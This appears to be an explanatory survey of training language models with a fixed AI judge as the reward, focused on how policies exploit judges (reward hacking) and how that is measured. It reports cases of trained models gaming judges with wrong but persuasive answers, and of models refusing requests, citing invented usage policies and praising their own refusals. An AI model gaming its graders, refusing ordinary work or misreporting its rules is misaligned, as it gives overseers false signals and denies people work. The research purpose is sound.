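# Training a weaker model with a stronger fixed model as the reward judge, and whether the judge still gets exploited

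## How a fixed judge supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one language model (the judge) scores the answers of another (the policy), and each round of training makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Developers use this method for tasks that no program can check, such as giving medical advice or summarizing a long document.

In one version of this setup, the judge is more capable than the policy, usually because it is a much larger model. Its weights don't change while the policy trains, so researchers call it fixed or frozen. Proponents argue that such a judge tells good answers from bad more reliably, keeps training stable and is hard to fool. How far this is true depends largely on how its scores are used to update the policy.

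### One step of training

In each training step, the policy receives a prompt and writes several answers, with some randomness so that they differ. The judge reads the prompt and each answer and returns a numerical reward. An update then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The updated policy receives the next prompts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

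Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a very simple version of this cycle. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompts were school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, so the fixed judge gave roughly 10,000 to 16,000 scores over a run of 150 to 250 steps.

To get from scores to weights, Wang used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The usual method before it trained a value model beside the policy, typically of about the same size, to predict how much reward to expect, and the policy learned from the difference between prediction and result. GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's own average score as the yardstick. If the judge gives the answers to one prompt the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then the advantage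 of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and every token of that answer receives the same advantage. *COPO* (2025), which builds on GRPO, describes the effect simply: answers above the group's average gain probability and answers below it lose some. Two brakes limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to move any token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. An optional penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it started, holds the policy near its starting point. Wang left the penalty out.

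In this example, the judge gives four answers to one problem scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.30. Only the first answer is right. The last column shows the advantages that an answer key would produce, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Judge's score | Advantage from the judge | Advantage from an answer key |
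|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 0.9 | +1.15 | +1.73 |
| Second (wrong) | 0.8 | +0.82 | −0.58 |
| Third (wrong) | 0.3 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| Fourth (wrong) | 0.2 | −1.15 | −0.58 |

The judge ranked the four answers sensibly, with the right one on top, but the update still reinforces the second answer about 70% as strongly as the first. Because the formula treats a mistaken 0.8 the same as a deserved one, whatever led the judge to score that answer highly becomes more common in the policy's later output.

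Wang's logs contain a real case with almost the same score. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find the total. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model nearly five times the policy's size, scored the answer 0.82 and accepted it. One such scoring error only adds noise to training. When these errors accumulate, so that the judge's scores rise but the answers get no better, the policy is exploiting the judge, which is a form of reward hacking.

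The formula uses only score differences within a group, so a judge that scores every answer to a prompt 0.1 too high does no harm. If the judge gives every answer the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. The training recipe of *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, discards such groups. The formula also divides by the standard deviation, which stretches small differences. Scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 yield advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, larger at the extremes than in the table above, even if the gap of 0.02 reflects only the judge's preference for certain phrasing.

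### Forms of judging

A language model produces text, which has to be converted into a number before it can serve as a reward. Wang's prompt shows the judge a problem and a solution, asks whether the final answer is correct, and requests a Yes or a No. The reward is how strongly the model favours Yes over No, rescaled to between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses nearly the same method to train small "student" models, and sets scores below a threshold to zero. The method is attractive because the judge needs to compute only one token per answer, which keeps compute low.

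Other designs average the judge's grades or verdicts to get the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the judge grade from 0 to 9 and use the expected score, so a judge that gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% awards 7.4. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) query the judge eight times on each answer and use the share of favourable verdicts, so six favourable verdicts give a reward of 0.75. The compute required grows quickly if the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train the policy, and another four to run the judge.

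The information given to the judge matters at least as much as the scale. A judge with a reference answer only has to compare two texts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference this makes on a small set of mathematics questions. GPT-4, the strongest judge the researchers had, accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut that to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. A judge can also misgrade a problem it is able to solve. In one elementary example from the paper, GPT-4 could find the right answer when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was grading still misled it.

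Training pipelines mix these forms. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three kinds of reward in a single stage: fixed rules where they suffice, scores from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a reference answer, and scores without a reference from a judge that the developers had trained on human preferences. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses the same 72-billion-parameter model with a reference, and compares a plain yes-or-no reward with one equal to the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict. Without a reference, the judge must determine on its own whether an answer is right, so its ability should matter most in that case.

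A rubric is a middle course: a list of weighted criteria, written for one prompt, against which the judge checks the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions this way, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge and rubrics of 7 to 20 items. In one variant the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

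$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall avoided. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that fails only the essential one still earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or about 0.66. In another variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which did better overall in Gunjal and colleagues' tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives undesirable properties negative weights and credits an answer for lacking them. Gunjal and colleagues had the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3-mini write their criteria from reference answers, so the rubric gives the judge part of what it needs to know.

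All of these forms score one answer at a time. The alternative is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Zheng and colleagues note that single scores can miss subtle differences, and that they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, so a careful comparison needs both orders. For a GRPO group of eight answers, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls to the judge, against eight for single scores. Liu and colleagues mainly used single scores because of this extra computation.

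### Why a model does the judging

Developers can use an automatic check where one exists, such as a program that compares a number with the answer key or runs tests on code. Kenton and colleagues list work that has no such check, such as summarising long documents or the logs of coding agents, open-ended research, and questions that depend on value judgments. People can grade this work, but Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and a training run like Wang's would need thousands of grades on answers the model had only just produced.

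The idea of using a model instead of people to judge responses goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A model wrote pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and a model then chose the better response in each pair according to one of about ten written principles. The researchers used these choices, together with human ratings of helpfulness, to train a separate judge, called a preference model, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

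*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared AI feedback directly with human feedback. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on human feedback, a difference small enough to be noise. The paper estimates that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The labelling model was much larger than the policy; when the two were the same size, the 71% fell to 68%.

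Lee and colleagues also removed the intermediate judge, which had been trained on the early policy's answers. As the policy changed, its new answers resembled those early ones less and less. In their "direct" version, which is the present form of the fixed judge, an off-the-shelf model rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training.

By 2025 the method had spread beyond preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the move from pairwise comparisons to rubric-based rewards, which extend training to domains without checkable answers, and the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 recipes both include scores from a judge. Practice in 2026 varies. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy acts as its own judge, grading answers against rubrics, and training improves its judging and answering together. Kenton and colleagues use a frozen judge that is weaker than the model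 being trained, to imitate a future in which an older model supervises its successor. A stronger fixed judge suits a developer who has access to a good large model and wants a better small one, but no such judge is available to the developer of the most capable model.

### The case for a stronger fixed judge

The argument can be put as five premises. Different works supply different parts of it.

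1. A more capable model discriminates better between good and bad answers. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that models identify harmful responses better as their general ability grows, and Gunjal and colleagues found larger judges closer to human preferences than smaller ones.

2. That advantage survives training. A judge that does well on a fixed set of test answers will also produce a better policy when thousands of updates push against its scores. Shen and colleagues make a claim of this kind: with a strong judge, they write, its scores alone train a student about as well as known answers do.

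3. A weaker policy cannot find the judge's errors. The thought is that fooling a grader takes at least the grader's level of skill, so what protects the judge is the capability gap, its lead over the policy on the task. Kenton and colleagues state the converse, that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Wang calls the general idea the gap account.

4. Fixing the judge keeps training stable at no great cost. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on models for chemistry, argues that a judge that changes during training gives the policy a moving target, and that with a frozen one any improvement must come from the policy. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that freezing stops the two models from adapting to each other. As for the cost, the worry is that a frozen judge falls behind as the policy's answers change. *Unlocking the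 Critic* (2026) reports that its frozen judge ranked right and wrong answers about as well late in training as early on, and that training ran as steadily as with a supervised reward.

5. The result holds across model families, so that a finding made with one developer's judge and policy carries over to another's. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations with a Qwen judge, had a DeepSeek judge score the same conversations. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 or higher on every component of the reward, from which the paper infers that a different judge would have driven training in the same direction.

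## What counts as exploiting a judge, and how it is measured

To test these premises, researchers need to know whether a judge's scores rise during training because the answers are getting better or because the policy is finding more of the judge's mistakes. The scores alone don't show which is happening, so researchers compare them with a more trusted measure that isn't used in training, such as an answer key or a panel of stronger models. This reference measure is often called "gold". Judge exploitation is a rise in the judge's score that comes from the judge's errors, without a matching rise in the reference measure.

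This definition applies to a training run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead defines a hack for a single answer: the training reward is above one threshold and the reference score is below another. Randy's 31 pictures would qualify. But judges also accept wrong answers before training starts, when nobody has exploited them yet. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore count only increases in accepted wrong answers. Their experiments track the share of outputs that use a given trick, are wrong and still pass the judge. Exploitation begins when that share is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive measurements.

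The starting level can be high. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school arithmetic, with the model grading its own answers and no answer key. The share of answers accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right went from 21% to 20%. The final gap of 74 points is striking, but 51 of those points were there before training. Zhou splits the acceptance rate $p$ into two parts:

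$$p = a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's accuracy, TPR is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. At the start, right answers contributed 0.20 and wrong answers 0.51. In one of the three runs, FPR then rose from 0.65 to 0.91, which raised the contribution from wrong answers to about 0.72 and left the contribution from right answers unchanged.

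The formula also caps the gap at the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only 9 points.

Judge exploitation is one of several behaviors called reward hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists others, such as passing a coding task's visible tests without solving the task, or tampering with the environment that runs the tests. It advises against pooling these behaviors into one rate.

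### Three look-alikes

Real improvement also raises the judge's scores, through the first part of Zhou's formula. The reference measure should reveal it, but a flat reference measure is harder to interpret because the training recipe may be too weak to teach the policy anything. Wang checked this by repeating the training with an answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the recipe works for that policy, and the judges caused its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so its flat accuracy under a judge is weak evidence about the judge.

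**Sharpening** is harder to spot. Suppose a policy writes the correct answer, 41, in half of its samples and various wrong numbers in the rest. If training raises the share of 41 to 90%, accuracy on sampled answers rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though 41 was already the policy's most common answer. Wang checked for this by also measuring greedy accuracy, where the policy always writes its most likely next token. After 50 steps against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, sampled accuracy had risen by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger. Greedy accuracy had risen by 0.4 and 3.5 points, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

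The runs with an answer key showed the same pattern at step 50, so sharpening isn't evidence of exploitation. But it can hide exploitation. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs with a judge, the trained model was already fooling the judge substantially before sampled accuracy peaked.

Much of the gain from reinforcement learning with true answers is similar. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models trained on the correctness of their final answers with the models they started from. On each of four test sets, problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added a net gain of at most 2.1 points. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or being right more consistently. Still, a true reward adds something beyond sharpening. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models purely to sharpen their outputs, and accuracy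 rose at first and then collapsed. Rewarding correct answers worked better throughout.

**An incomplete rubric** lets a policy raise its score without any mistake by the judge. If the criteria list facts to mention and none penalises padding, a judge that applies every criterion correctly will give full marks to a bloated answer that mentions every fact. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates this from judge error with two comparisons. It attributes the problem to the judge if the training judge credits an answer with meeting a criterion and a panel of stronger models disagrees. It attributes the problem to the rubric if strong models prefer the trained policy when they grade with the rubric, but prefer the starting model when they grade without it. The paper calls both reward hacking, but only the first is judge exploitation. A better judge does not fix the second,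 because it applies the same flawed rubric more faithfully.

### Overoptimisation

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring exploitation against human judgment would have taken too many ratings, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model then served as the fixed judge for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, while the large model was used only to score the policy's answers.

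The judge's score kept climbing, while the reference score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation, and they fitted a curve to it for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

$R$ is the gain in the reference score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the policy gains early on, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains shrink and reverse with further training. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 55.

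In the fits for reinforcement learning, $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the judge grew, while $\alpha$ could stay the same for every size of judge. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of 20. A larger judge therefore allows longer training and a better policy, but the reference score still falls eventually for any $\beta$ above zero. In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and didn't improve the reference score at a given distance.

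The formula is an empirical fit, and it can't be right at the beginning, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives with a finite slope, but these either predicted later training worse or needed an extra parameter.

For the reference score to fall rather than level off, the judge must become less reliable on the kind of answers that training produces. For example, a judge trained on examples where longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the judge isn't enough to explain the fall. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the score would be real and the reference score would keep rising.

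Gao and colleagues also trained a larger policy with 6 billion parameters. It started out better and gained less, but its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between judge and reference was nearly the same as for the 1.2-billion-parameter policy. This held with a 12-million-parameter judge and roughly held with a 3-billion-parameter one. The result with the larger judge is some evidence against the idea that the capability gap protects the judge, because that judge was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. But the comparison covers only two policies, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

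More recent experiments don't always show accuracy rising and then falling. Kenton and colleagues found that, with their weaker judge, accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. Liu and colleagues saw a similar divergence with judges that don't reason before scoring. But in Zhou's main experiment, accuracy never rose. In Wang's, none of the 12 pairings of judge and policy gained more than 4 points of greedy accuracy, and under the worst judge the smaller policy fell from 33% to 2%. Wang therefore avoids the word "overoptimisation" and measures how fast and how far training exploits errors that the judge had from the start.

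The difference matters to a developer because stopping a run at its peak helps only if performance rises before it falls. Part of the difference may come from the set-ups, since Zhou deliberately suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and Wang's smaller policy learned little even from an answer key.

### The fooled fraction

Wang's measure asks how many of the wrong answers that the judge could still be fooled by have started to fool it. Before training, Wang sets the judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepts 80% of right answers, and records the false-positive rate at that threshold, $\text{FPR}_0$. The fooled fraction later in training is

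$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.161 at the start of training to about 0.47 late in training. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the judge would accept 161 and reject 839 at the start. Late in training, it would accept about 470, which is about 309 more. Dividing 309 by 839 gives an $h$ of about 0.37.

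The division makes judges with different starting points comparable. A judge that already accepts 45% of wrong answers can't get worse by more than 55 points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge got worse by nearly that much, with an $h$ of 0.98. However, $h$ ignores the errors a judge makes at the start, which reward wrong answers just as much as new errors do. A judge with a low $h$ has not got much worse, but it may have been bad to begin with.

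The wrong answers also change during training. As a policy masters the easy problems, more of its wrong answers come from hard ones, which may also be harder for the judge to check. To test whether this explained the result, Wang recomputed $h$ on 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training, and the values hardly changed.

The program that reads the final answers can also mark right answers wrong. Wang examined 300 answers that the judges had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that 17 were right. Correcting these errors made almost no difference to $h$ in most of the settings examined, but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.37 for the larger policy under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Such errors make the best judges look worse than they are, since a good judge is more likely to accept an answer because it is right.

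### The Matthews correlation

Kenton and colleagues instead treat the judge as a classifier and track how well its verdicts match the truth. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{R_{\text{yes}} W_{\text{no}} - R_{\text{no}} W_{\text{yes}}}{\sqrt{(R_{\text{yes}}+R_{\text{no}})(W_{\text{yes}}+W_{\text{no}})(R_{\text{yes}}+W_{\text{yes}})(R_{\text{no}}+W_{\text{no}})}}$$

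$R_{\text{yes}}$ and $R_{\text{no}}$ are the counts of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $W_{\text{yes}}$ and $W_{\text{no}}$ are the same counts for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this number over training. The table shows this number and the fooled fraction for 1,000 invented answers.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Matthews correlation | Fooled fraction |
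|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 540 | 60 | 80 | 320 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Judge fooled | 570 | 30 | 280 | 120 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Policy improved, judge unchanged | 855 | 95 | 10 | 40 | 0.45 | 0 |

The Matthews correlation uses all four counts, so it also falls if the judge starts rejecting right answers, which the fooled fraction does not measure. This matters for Kenton and colleagues' work because some of their experiments add a critic, whose reward depends on persuading the judge that an answer is wrong.

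The last row shows that the correlation can fall without the judge getting worse. The judge still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but the correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.45 because the policy now makes so few mistakes that most of the answers the judge rejects are right. Kenton and colleagues chose this measure partly because an imbalance between right and wrong answers affects it less than it affects plain accuracy, but the effect remains, so a falling correlation has to be read alongside the policy's accuracy. In their run without a critic, accuracy eventually fell too, so an improving policy can't explain the drop in correlation there.

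### Newly credited criteria

Neither measure works for a medical answer that meets some criteria and misses others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* grades the policy on the same 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. It takes the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't at the previous check, and asks three stronger models from different developers whether the answer meets each one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three models reject.

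Suppose the judge newly credits five criteria, with weights of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, a total of 3.7. All three models reject one of weight 1.0 and one of weight 0.7, so the rate is 1.7 / 3.7, or 46%. If only two of the three reject the other criterion of weight 1.0, it doesn't count. A majority rule would count it, raising the rate to 73%. The paper describes its rates as lower bounds because it counts only criteria that all three models reject.

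Looking only at new credits focuses the measure on what training changes, but it also selects for the judge's random errors. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on a criterion will sometimes credit it after rejecting it before, even if the policy has learned nothing. In one medical run the rate was already 39% at the first check, so the paper also reports the change since then. That change is ambiguous too, because the rate can rise when genuine improvements become rarer and the number of errors stays the same. The measure also can't detect a faulty rubric, because the panel grades against the same criteria.

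### When the reference can be fooled

Persuasive wording can't change whether an answer matches an answer key, but the key covers only the final answer, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning counts as a success. Answer keys also exist mainly for the tasks that least need a judge. For other tasks, the reference is usually another model, and exploitation that works on both models looks like improvement.

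Liu and colleagues found that the reference judge can be exploited too. Their reference was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Models trained against the smaller judges that reason got very high reference scores, which would mean no exploitation under any of the definitions above. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had refused the request, cited a usage policy they had made up, and then praised their own refusal. The smaller judges had learned from the reference model, so they were likely to share its blind spots. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own set-up.

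Using a panel of models from different developers as the reference can still overstate the policy's gain. Zhou gave the answers from one run to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 44% to 55% during training, although the policy had never trained against the Llama or Gemma models. With Zhou's rates, the formula for $p$ implies that the panel would have accepted about 50% of all answers before training and 57% after, a gain of 7 points where the answer key shows none.

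The panel in the rubric study consists of much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), and the researchers compared its members' grades with those of medical and science experts. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two training judges, scored about 75, which supports trusting the panel when the two disagree. But GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80, so the experts' grades give no clear reason to trust the panel over that judge.

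## What makes a judge stronger, and whether accuracy on tests carries into training

The first two premises of the case for a strong fixed judge are that a more capable model is more reliable at telling good answers from bad, and that this advantage persists when its verdicts are used as rewards in training. Both depend on what "stronger" means. A stronger judge can have more parameters, be better at solving the task itself, be better at telling good answers from bad (discrimination), or reason more before each verdict. These qualities often increase together, but several experiments separate them.

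### Size, skill, discrimination and reasoning

Within one model family, larger judges are usually better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wang measured this with AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.740, 0.844 and 0.885 on the smaller policy's arithmetic answers. Size predicts AUC less well across families. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters reached 0.842, no better than the Qwen judge with 3 billion.

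A judge's AUC also depends on which policy's answers it grades. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.740 on the smaller policy's answers but only 0.677 on the larger policy's, perhaps because a better policy's mistakes are harder to spot.

Solving a problem and grading an answer to it are different skills. GPT-4, for example, misgraded a problem that it could solve. Wang's smallest judge, Qwen3-0.6B, is less than half the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and solved slightly fewer test problems (58.5% against 60.5%), but its AUC on the same answers was slightly higher (0.702 against 0.677). Wang computed no margin of error for this difference, so it shows only that the smaller model had no clear disadvantage as a judge.

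The way developers extract a verdict from a model can matter more than the model's size. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models whether answers to science questions met the criteria of a rubric. They measured agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts by macro-F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts scored 0.443. The researchers then left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to predict the verdict from its internal activations. The probe scored 0.835, while the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.609. The small model's activations therefore held much of the information needed to judge, but its written verdicts didn't convey it.

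Reasoning before a verdict doesn't always help either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges grade medical and scientific answers against rubrics and write a short critique either before or after each verdict. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, putting the verdict first produced the better policy in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique can make its verdict less accurate. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the order made little consistent difference. A critique written after a verdict cannot change it, yet the verdict-first judge often also did better than a judge that wrote no critique, so some of these gaps may be noise.

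### Why a weak policy needs a more discriminating judge

A judge that tells right answers from wrong ones fairly well can still give a weak policy a poor training signal, because most of the policy's answers are wrong. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and 250 are right. A judge that accepts 80% of the right answers accepts 200 of them. If its false-positive rate is 16%, it also accepts 120 of the 750 wrong answers, so about 38% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If its false-positive rate is 45%, it accepts about 338 wrong answers, and about 63% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

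Wang's 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judges started with roughly these false-positive rates when judging the smaller policy, whose sampled answers were right 22% to 24% of the time. Most of the answers the smaller judge accepted were therefore wrong before the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

In the symbols used earlier for Zhou's formula, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

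$$\frac{(1-a)\,\text{FPR}}{a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}}$$

If three in four answers were right, only about 6% and 16% of the answers the same two judges accept would be wrong. To keep that share at 10%, a judge could have a false-positive rate of about 0.27 with this better policy, but only about 0.03 with the policy that is right one time in four. So a weaker policy needs a judge with a lower false-positive rate, even though the policy's mistakes may be easier to spot.

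Training can still work when the judge accepts this many wrong answers, because right answers earn the reward more often than wrong ones. But if the accepted wrong answers share a feature, such as a fluent layout, training reinforces that feature too. The calculation also assumes a yes-or-no reward, whereas Wang used graded scores, which carry more information.

### Larger judges for creative writing

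Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the size of both judge and policy on creative writing, which has no answer key. They used pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as their reference measure. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

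The reference labelled about 21,800 more pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used these labels to train the judges, which were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They made two versions of each model, an answer-only judge that names the better story immediately and a reasoning judge that writes out its reasoning first.

The researchers then used each judge, kept fixed, to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If its verdicts cancelled out, the trainer discarded the pair. Otherwise, direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the preferred story more likely relative to the rejected one. To track progress over about 460 steps, the researchers had the reference compare stories from different stages and runs, and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.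 A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

Judges larger than the policy brought clear gains. A 4-billion-parameter policy's five highest ratings in a run averaged 1467 with an answer-only judge of its own size, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The 163-point gap between the policies trained with the smallest and largest judges corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. By the same measure, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1645, so enlarging the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters helped nearly as much as doubling the size of the policy.

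With reasoning judges the pattern was less regular, and the policy did slightly better with the 8-billion-parameter judge (1488) than with the 14-billion-parameter one (1437). A curve fitted to all 16 combinations shows a gain of about 136 points each time the size of an answer-only judge doubles, and about 116 for a reasoning judge. These estimates are rough because there were few combinations and each was run only once.

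Another reason for caution is that the same reference model provided the labels used to train the judges and then rated the policies. A larger judge may have done better partly because it matched the reference more closely, which improves the stories only if the reference's ratings reflect story quality.

A judge's size seems to matter less when it receives the knowledge it needs. *QUBRIC* (2026), which gives judges detailed rubrics, trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a proprietary Claude Sonnet model, and the resulting policies were of comparable quality. The paper concludes that reliable and discriminating use of the rubric matters more than general capability. In *ExpRL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge with access to reference answers improved an 8-billion-parameter policy. Judges still need a minimum of ability.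 A 0.6-billion-parameter judge misplaced mathematics answers at nearly the same rate, between 47.5% and 48.6%, whether it received a correct reference, a wrong one or none.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

On the fixed test, Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than answer-only judges of every size. But policies trained with an answer-only judge usually finished ahead of those trained with a reasoning judge of the same size. The table shows the lead for each pair, using the average of each run's five highest ratings.

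| Policy (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Lead with the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 193 | 134 to 257 |
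| 8 billion | 4 billion | 243 | 189 to 343 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings, by a clear margin in five. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

One run shows a pattern typical of judge exploitation. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions can be compared.

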